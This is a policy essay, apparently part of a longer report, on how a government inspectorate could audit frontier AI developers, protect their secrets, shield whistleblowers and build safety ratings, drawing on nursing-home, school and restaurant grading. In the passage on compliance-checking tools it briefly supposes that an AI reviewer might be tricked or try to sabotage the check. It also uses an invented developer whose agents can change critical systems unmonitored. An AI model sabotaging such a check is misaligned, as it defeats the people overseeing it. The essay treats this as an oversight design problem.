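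The levels measure how confident an auditor is in the findings, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards were terrible. The costs are very uncertain. Several contributors to the paper also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from demand for audits. Still, the framework requires auditors to state what they have taken on trust, which a simple pass would not show.

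METR's work at OpenAI does not fit neatly into any level. The investigators read far more internal records than AAL-1 requires, but they could not run the main model, which an AAL-1 auditor would expect to do. A resident inspectorate would aim for AAL-3, because it would stay for years and could look into anything. However, the paper described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible in January 2026, partly because the tools for tracking computing power were not ready. It expressed hope that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if investment began soon. Even if Congress gave them AAL-3 access, inspectors might therefore reach only AAL-2 conclusions for some time, and they should say so in their reports.

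A law should also list the materials that inspectors may see. The nuclear rule gives inspectors the same access as regular employees, which would leave out too much at an AI developer. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the refusal as evidence against the developer, as financial auditors do. An inspectorate could record the refusal as a finding and ask a court to enforce its right of access.

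### Four kinds of secret

Inspectors would handle several kinds of confidential material, and each needs different treatment.

Trade secrets, such as training methods, are valuable because competitors do not have them. The main risk is that an inspector reveals them to a rival or later takes a job with one. Many of these secrets lose value within a few years as other companies catch up, so the duty to protect them need not be permanent.

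Security-sensitive details, such as an unrepaired flaw in a monitoring system, would help someone attack the company or misuse its models. The flaw may become harmless once the company fixes it, but stolen weights remain dangerous for as long as the model does. Brundage and colleagues say that thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

User data belongs mostly to people who never agreed to an inspection. Customers tell chatbots about illnesses, legal disputes and business plans. An inspector checking whether a safeguard works rarely needs to know whose conversation triggered it, so the developer could remove names before showing a sample. The inspector would then have to check occasionally that the developer had not also removed inconvenient conversations.

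Classified material usually comes from the government rather than the developer. A tester may need classified knowledge of weapons to judge whether a model's answer would work, and the company's own engineers may then not be cleared to read the result. Each inspection team would need some members with security clearances, and each developer would need a few cleared employees to act on findings. Most inspectors could work without clearance, which would make recruitment faster.

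*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides developers' information by who should receive it. Details of current and planned training runs would go only to the government. Information on harms, test results and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that share the same kind of information. This division is a useful starting point for an inspectorate deciding whom to tell about a flaw that several companies may have. But the paper acknowledges that the categories overlap. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage.

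### What American officials may disclose

The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authority. The penalties include up to a year in prison and loss of the official's job. The Act would cover most of what an AI inspector learned about a developer's methods. It mainly concerns government employees, so Congress would need to extend similar penalties to contractors who joined an inspection.

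Companies also worry that a competitor or journalist could obtain their documents from the agency. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government received from others. In a 2019 case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption covers information a company normally keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. Agencies generally warn a company before releasing its commercial information, and the company can sue to stop the release.

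It is less clear whether an agency could withhold an inspector's own analysis. FOIA's commercial exemption protects information a company supplied, including passages in a government report that would reveal it, but it doesn't automatically cover an inspector's opinion that a safeguard is weak. FOIA has a separate exemption for bank examination reports. Congress could create one for AI inspections, but a blanket exemption would also hide an inspector's failure to notice an obvious fault. A better law would protect particular kinds of information and require the agency to release the rest.

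### Working on site instead of taking copies

If inspectors examine sensitive material on the company's premises, the government does not have to store another copy that someone could steal. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored computers and "clean rooms", which are secure places where approved people can study confidential records. Companies already use similar arrangements when one considers buying another. An agency could also limit each inspector to the material needed for their task.

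A developer that controls the room where inspectors work may be able to see what they test. It could then improve its results on those tests without making its models safer. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip, can run a test so that neither side sees the other's secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until this method works on frontier models, inspectors will need to have their own equipment in the building and run some tests without warning.

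Inspectors would still take notes out of the building, and a hacker might find their record of unrepaired flaws at six developers more useful than any one company's files. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a regime in which the government would inspect developers in person and try to break into their systems. An inspectorate should let another agency test its security in the same way.

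### Tools that report only whether a company complied

Another way to limit exposure is to have an AI system examine a company's code, experiment records and documents, and tell inspectors only about possible violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers this as one option for countries that want to check that nobody is doing banned research. Inspectors would learn that a piece of code broke a rule without seeing the rest of the company's methods.

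Scher identifies two difficulties, which are making sure the tool has examined all the right code every time and trusting the AI doing the review. The AI might lack the necessary skill, someone might trick it, or it might even try to sabotage the check. A false alarm would also cause trouble, because a person would have to look at the code to settle it.

Such a tool could check compliance with a precise rule, such as a requirement that every AI agent with access to customer data have a monitor. It would be much less useful for open-ended inspection. METR found weaknesses at Anthropic by trying things the company had not anticipated, and a compliance rule can't be written for a problem nobody has thought of. Screening tools could save inspectors time on routine questions, but inspectors should still be able to investigate beyond the tools' answers.

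### What the public could see, and when

Secrecy can easily spread from a company's information to the government's own work, as it did at the US centre, which stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter that month asking two White House officials about the decision. Some details of the tests could help an attacker, but a published summary could leave them out.

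Bank regulators can argue that publishing a bad rating might start a run. An AI developer could lose customers after a bad report, but it is unlikely to collapse in two days because of it. The strongest reason for delay is that a company needs time to repair a flaw before attackers learn about it. Security researchers already deal with this by telling the company first and publishing later, often after about 90 days. An inspectorate could follow a similar timetable:

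- Each quarter it would publish the number of inspectors at each developer, any refusals of access, and the number of open findings by seriousness and age.
- It would publish each serious finding once the company had fixed the fault, or after 90 days, leaving out details that would still help an attacker.
- It would warn people outside the company immediately if they needed to protect themselves, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.
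- Once a year it would explain what it had been unable to check and how confident it was in its main conclusions.

The company's reply should appear beside the finding so readers can see what the company disputes. If the agency needed longer than 90 days, a senior official should have to give written reasons to an inspector general, who could read the full file. Congressional committees should be able to see unredacted reports under suitable security rules. Putting the timetable in a statute would make it harder for a future White House to stop publication by instructing the agency.

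### Staff who talk to inspectors

Inspectors learn some of the most important facts from employees, who may fear for their jobs, especially since OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact. A law should therefore state that employees may give inspectors any safety-relevant information, including trade secrets, despite any confidentiality agreement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already forbids companies to use such agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law.

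The strongest whistleblower protections in California's law on frontier developers cover employees whose work involves serious safety risks, and mainly when they report a grave danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who reports that nobody reads the night-time alerts may not qualify. Federal nuclear law is closer to what AI inspectors would need, because it protects workers who raise ordinary safety concerns and lets them seek their jobs back through the Labor Department if they are fired for it.

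Legal protection against retaliation often comes too late, because a dismissed employee may wait years for a decision. Inspectors can reduce the risk of retaliation earlier by making interviews routine. If they spoke privately to 20 randomly chosen employees every month, managers could not easily tell which one had raised a concern. Employees should also be able to contact an inspector outside the office, since a company can see who books a meeting room or sends a message on its network.

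If a developer dismissed or demoted someone who had recently spoken to an inspector, the agency could require the developer to explain the decision in confidence within a few days. Some dismissals would be justified, and speaking to an inspector should not protect employees from discipline for selling secrets, but the requirement would at least let the agency see the evidence.

Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the SEC does. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in major cases, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, and the same percentages of that would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not compensate a researcher for losing a job at a frontier developer. Rewards could also encourage employees to delay reporting a problem until it would bring a larger penalty. Rewards would be most useful for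 exposing deliberate concealment, such as a hidden training run, which inspectors are least likely to discover on their own.

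## How a safety rating for AI developers could be built

A list of 40 findings at one developer is hard to compare with a list of 15 at another. A rating would make the comparison easier, but the regulator would first have to decide what to grade, who gives the scores and how to combine them. It would also have to decide how often to revise the rating, whether to publish it and what consequences a bad score should have. Governments have already made these choices for nursing homes, schools and restaurants, and some of those choices turned out badly.

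### Processes, outcomes or capabilities

A regulator could rate a developer on its outcomes, its models' capabilities, or its processes. Outcomes such as serious incidents matter most to the public, but they are rare, and a rating based on them would come too late to prevent the harm. Capability tests measure how much damage a model could do, but show little about how carefully the company handles it. That leaves processes, which inspectors can already check.

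Grading processes risks giving companies credit for paperwork. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' plans use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. An inspector would learn more by asking what the company did the last time a test went badly. Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* usefully suggests that supervisors should see whatever evidence the developer's own safety team relies on or ought to rely on.

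Capabilities should still affect how much a regulator expects. Security that is good enough for a model two years behind the frontier may be inadequate for one that can plan a cyberattack. The regulator could place each developer in a capability tier, publish the tier separately from the score, and require more of developers in higher tiers for the same score. A developer's score might then fall as soon as it started using a stronger model, even if its safeguards had not changed, and the lower score would be right.

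Each score also needs a description that an inspector can check. For internal use of models, a 1 could mean that monitors cover every AI agent and staff review serious alerts within an hour. A 3 could mean that some agents have no monitor but cannot reach critical systems. A 5 could mean that agents can change critical systems and nobody reads the alerts.

### Who gives the scores

American nursing homes supply part of the evidence for their own ratings. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, rates each home from one star (worst) to five (best). *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) describes how the system worked in California between 2009 and 2013. CMS started with a home's star rating from an on-site inspection, then adjusted it using the home's own reports on staffing and quality of care. It added a star for each of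 these two areas rated five stars and subtracted one for each rated one star.

An average home, with three stars from inspectors, could therefore reach five overall, and 125 did. Only four fell from five to three. Homes also had a financial reason to report good results, because average profit per resident was $16.88 a day at five-star homes and $10.44 at three-star homes.

The share of homes claiming four or five stars for quality rose from about 40 per cent in 2009 to 60 per cent in 2013, while the inspection stars stayed flat. This is weak evidence of inflation, because CMS awards inspection stars largely on a curve. The stronger evidence is that the self-reported scores barely matched the inspectors' scores, and that homes that had raised their overall rating through self-reports were no better, judging by complaints, than other homes with the same inspection stars. Han and his co-authors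 estimated that about 6 per cent of the homes they had reason to suspect were probably inflating their reports.

Later research compared what homes reported with hospital records. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general, found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls. Sanghavi and Chen's *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (2023) found that homes that reported under half of their serious falls averaged 3.69 on the self-reported quality rating, against 3.52 for homes that reported over 80 per cent. Inspectors rated the first group lower, at 2.69 against 2.84. Both differences are small.

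An AI regulator that counted the incidents each developer disclosed would create the same incentive. It should instead take a random sample of agents' records, look for incidents, and check how many the developer had reported. If inspectors found 20 and the developer had reported 12 of them, its reporting rate would be about 60 per cent, however many incidents it had. CMS has taken a similar step by drawing staffing figures from payroll data and some quality measures from insurance claims, but *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* (2026) still calls the star system "an unreliable performance measure".

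Inspectors can also disagree. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Daniel Ho of Stanford Law School found significant inconsistencies between restaurant inspectors' scores in New York. At AI developers, resident inspectors could collect the evidence, and a separate government panel could score all the companies in the same month. Panel members could score separately before conferring, as in a Delphi study, and publish the spread of their scores. Resident inspectors would not have to grade people they see every day, but the panel would need to question the inspectors about anything the written evidence left out.

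### One bad score out of five

Suppose the panel has graded Developer X, an invented company, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst):

| Component | Score | What inspectors found |
|---|---:|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | Thorough tests of every model, with outside checks |
| Security | 2 | Strong protection of model weights, with minor gaps |
| Safeguards | 2 | Few successful attempts to misuse its products |
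| Incident reporting | 2 | Nearly all incidents reported on time |
| Internal use of models | 5 | Agents can change critical systems, and nobody reads the alerts at night |

The average is (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 5) ÷ 5 = 2.4, which looks satisfactory. The Future of Life Institute also averages its domain grades.

Giving internal use more weight would not solve the problem. The other four scores average 1.75, so internal use would need about 69 per cent of the weight to bring the composite to 4, and a terrible security score would then barely change the composite.

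Multiplying the scores, as the 2024 grading rubric for safety frameworks suggests, helps only a little. The scale first has to be reversed so that 5 is best, which gives Developer X scores of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1. Their product is 320, and its fifth root is about 3.2, or 2.8 on the original scale. That is worse than the average of 2.4 but still not alarming.

A regulator could instead say that the composite may be at most one step better than the worst component:

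composite = the average or (worst score − 1), whichever is higher

This gives Developer X a 4 overall. Because of the one-step allowance, its rating differs from that of a company with a 5 in everything, which would get a 5.

An action table, like the one for nuclear plants, does not need a composite at all. This version responds to the worst component:

| Worst score | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Routine inspection |
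| 3 | Extra inspection of that area, and a written plan to fix it |
| 4 | A specialist check of how far the problem extends, and no expansion of the affected activity |
| 5 | Immediate restrictions on the affected activity until inspectors confirm the repair |

Developer X would have to stop its agents from changing critical systems until it had someone to watch them, but it could carry on with everything else.

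Averaging component ratings works when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a bank with plenty of capital can survive a year of poor earnings. But good incident reports will not stop an agent that is already inside another company's systems. For catastrophic risks, the worst component rating should determine the response, and the regulator does not need a composite rating. If Congress requires a single rating, the one-step rule is much safer than an average.

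### The cost in false alarms

The more a single bad score matters, the more damage a mistake can do. Suppose that a developer deserves a 2 in all five components, and that inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly giving it a 5 in each. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

or 23 per cent. With six such developers, the regulator would wrongly restrict one or two of them in a typical round of grading. Under an average, one mistaken 5 would move the composite only from 2 to 2.6.

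Such a rule can seriously harm the people it grades, as a case from England shows. Until 2024, the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, gave each school an overall grade, and it rated any school that failed on safeguarding (protecting children from harm) "inadequate" overall. In November 2022, inspectors visited Caversham Primary School in Reading. The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, and a coroner concluded that the inspection had contributed to her death.

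In *Ruth Perry*, the coroner (Connor, 2023) noted that a school that was good in every respect except for safeguarding problems it could quickly fix would get the same "inadequate" grade as a school that was dreadful throughout. At Caversham, the longest estimate of the time needed to fix the problems was 30 working days. The grade was only part of what went wrong, as Connor also criticised how inspectors conducted the visit and the confidentiality rules that followed it.

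The government first softened the consequences. In its reply to the coroner, the Department for Education (2023) said inspectors would return within three months to a school that had failed solely on safeguarding, so that the school could lose the grade quickly. In September 2024, a new government abolished the overall grade. According to *Single headline Ofsted grades scrapped in landmark school reform*, schools would still receive four separate grades until fuller report cards replaced them. Whittaker, in *Headline Ofsted grades scrapped with immediate effect*, notes that a school could still face intervention if it failed on any of the four or on safeguarding.

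England therefore dropped the overall label but kept the trigger. An AI regulator could do the same, and say that Developer X had a serious problem with internal use without calling the whole company unsafe.

The inspectorate could also reduce the harm from mistakes by sending a second team to check every score of 5 within a few days. If each team wrongly gave a component a 5 in 5 per cent of cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly give the same component a 5 in 0.25 per cent of cases. The chance of this happening in at least one of the five components would be about 1 per cent. However, if each team independently finds only 60 per cent of real faults, both would find the same fault only 36 per cent of the time. The restriction triggered by a 5 should therefore begin after the first team's score and last until the second team has positive evidence that the activity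 is safe. A false alarm would restrict a sound developer's work for several days, but this is justified to contain a fault that could injure outsiders.

### What a good grade proves

A developer might pass its inspection because it is sound or because inspectors missed something. Suppose that 10 per cent of developers hide a serious fault, that inspection catches 60 per cent of those faults, and that inspectors wrongly fail 10 per cent of sound developers. In 1,000 inspections, the results would be:

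| | Fail | Pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer hides a serious fault | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Developer is sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 850 developers that pass, 40 have a serious fault, or about 5 per cent, which is half the original risk. Of the 150 that fail, 60 have one, or 40 per cent, which is four times the original risk. Most developers that fail still have no serious fault, so a fail is a good reason to investigate a company further but a poor reason to close it.

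If inspectors caught 90 per cent of faults, the chance of a fault after a pass would fall to about 1 per cent. Halving false alarms would hardly change the chance of a fault after a pass, but it would raise the chance of a fault after a fail from 40 to 57 per cent. A regulator that wants a good grade to be reassuring should therefore concentrate on finding more real faults.

The starting figure also matters, and nobody knows what it is for AI. If 30 per cent of developers hid a serious fault, a developer that passed would still have a 16 per cent chance of having one. If all six frontier developers passed under the original assumptions, and faults were independent, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one had a serious fault.

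Two independent inspections would reduce the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent, but a second team that uses the same methods as the first would help less, because it will tend to miss the same faults. Each published grade should therefore come with a statement of how much access the inspectors had, such as the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Grades in restaurant windows

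The best-known case for publishing grades comes from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows, though some cities took months to make display compulsory.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Restaurants with an A earned 5 per cent more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent, which suggested that scores had risen because kitchens were cleaner and not just because inspectors had become more generous.

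The study, published in 2003, influenced governments around the world, but nobody re-examined it for nearly 15 years. Nearly 30 jurisdictions went on to adopt restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates that a later team identified.

When that team collected more years of data, the effect disappeared (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*). A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began, and illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. The original method also depended on the assumption that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Without that assumption, the grades had no detectable effect on illness.

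In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it would be hard to distinguish an effect that spread so evenly from no effect.

Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The evidence still suggests that customers notice public grades and that scores rise after publication. The evidence that grades make anyone safer is much weaker, and without the finding that illness fell, the higher scores could reflect generous grading by inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego.

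Public grades may put even less pressure on AI developers. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, but a business that buys Developer X's products faces little of the risk from agents inside Developer X. If the products work well, the business may not care that Developer X scored a 5 for internal use. Officials would have to apply the pressure through the action table.

Publishing the scores would still let Congress and the press see whether officials had responded to a bad one. The regulator should publish each component score with its date and reasons, and treat sensitive details the same way it would in a finding.

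### Too few developers to test the rating

It would take many years to learn from accidents whether the scores reflected safety. Ho's team studied the Los Angeles data because it was planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. It found that food-borne illness varied so much that even a 20 per cent fall would be hard to detect, and explained that a small number of outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions. Detecting an effect would be harder still for frontier AI developers, because there are only about six in the United States, compared with more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles at the time.

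Suppose the rating works well, and three developers with poor grades each have a one-in-five chance of a serious incident each year, while three with good grades each have a one-in-15 chance. Over ten years, the first group would have about six incidents and the second about two. That difference would not be strong evidence that the rating works, because if the rating were worthless and each of the eight incidents were equally likely to happen in either group, the poorly rated group would still have six or more about one time in seven.

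By then the companies, their models and probably the rating would have changed. A successful rating would also remove some of the evidence that it works, because a developer that fixed its faults after a bad score might never have the accident that its score predicted. These problems arise even for ordinary incidents, while the catastrophes that most concern the public would provide no data because, with luck, they would never happen.

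The regulator can test some parts of the rating sooner. Two teams could inspect the same developer without sharing notes. If the second team found ten faults and the first had found six of those ten, the first team's estimated detection rate would be roughly 60 per cent. The true rate would probably be lower, because both teams will tend to find the same easy faults. Planted faults could test the inspectors as well as their AI tools.

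These tests measure whether inspectors find faults and agree on scores. They cannot show that a developer rated 2 is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one rated 4, and the regulator should say so whenever it publishes the scores. It should also give outside researchers the underlying data from the start, so that a mistake like the one in the restaurant research does not last 15 years.

### When to change a grade

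Long gaps between inspections can make even a good grade misleading. Caversham had gone 13 years without an inspection because Ofsted used to exempt schools it had rated outstanding from routine inspections. American nursing homes are inspected more often, every 9 to 15 months, but critics cited in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* say the visits are predictable enough for homes to tidy up beforehand.

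A yearly grade would go out of date much sooner at an AI developer. Suppose a company replaces its main internal model every four months and the panel takes two months to agree on its scores. If inspectors examined a model when it was new, the grade would describe the model in use for only two months. For the ten months until the next grade, it would describe a model the company had replaced.

Not every component changes that fast. A company's habits in reporting incidents or assessing risks may last through several models, so a yearly score could be enough for those. Safeguards and internal use depend much more on the current model and what it is allowed to do. The regulator should rescore the affected components whenever one of these events occurs:

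- the developer starts using a substantially more capable model internally
- it gives agents access to critical systems, or removes a monitor
- it has a serious incident, or another developer with a similar system has one
- it weakens a published safety commitment
- inspectors confirm that it has repaired a fault

The last of these lets a company improve its score without waiting for the next annual review, which gives it a reason to repair faults quickly. The regulator would mark the old score as under review on the day of the event and publish a new one within 30 days. If the evidence was incomplete, it would issue a provisional score, whereas the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank waited.

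This would take a manageable number of people. If six developers each had ten such events a year, and each event took three inspectors two weeks, the work would total 360 person-weeks a year, or about eight full-time staff. But if every minor update counted as an event, inspectors would soon have little time for other work.

Developers would have to report these events, and some might split one large change into several small ones to avoid a review. Automatic monitoring could help. Bennett points to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which uses software to search reports of every trade on American securities markets for signs of manipulation. A developer could similarly send the regulator daily figures on how many agents it runs, how many have monitors and how long staff take to review alerts. A sudden change would prompt a visit. As Bennett warns, such monitoring works only with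 highly standardised data, so resident inspectors should also be able to request a new score when something looks wrong.
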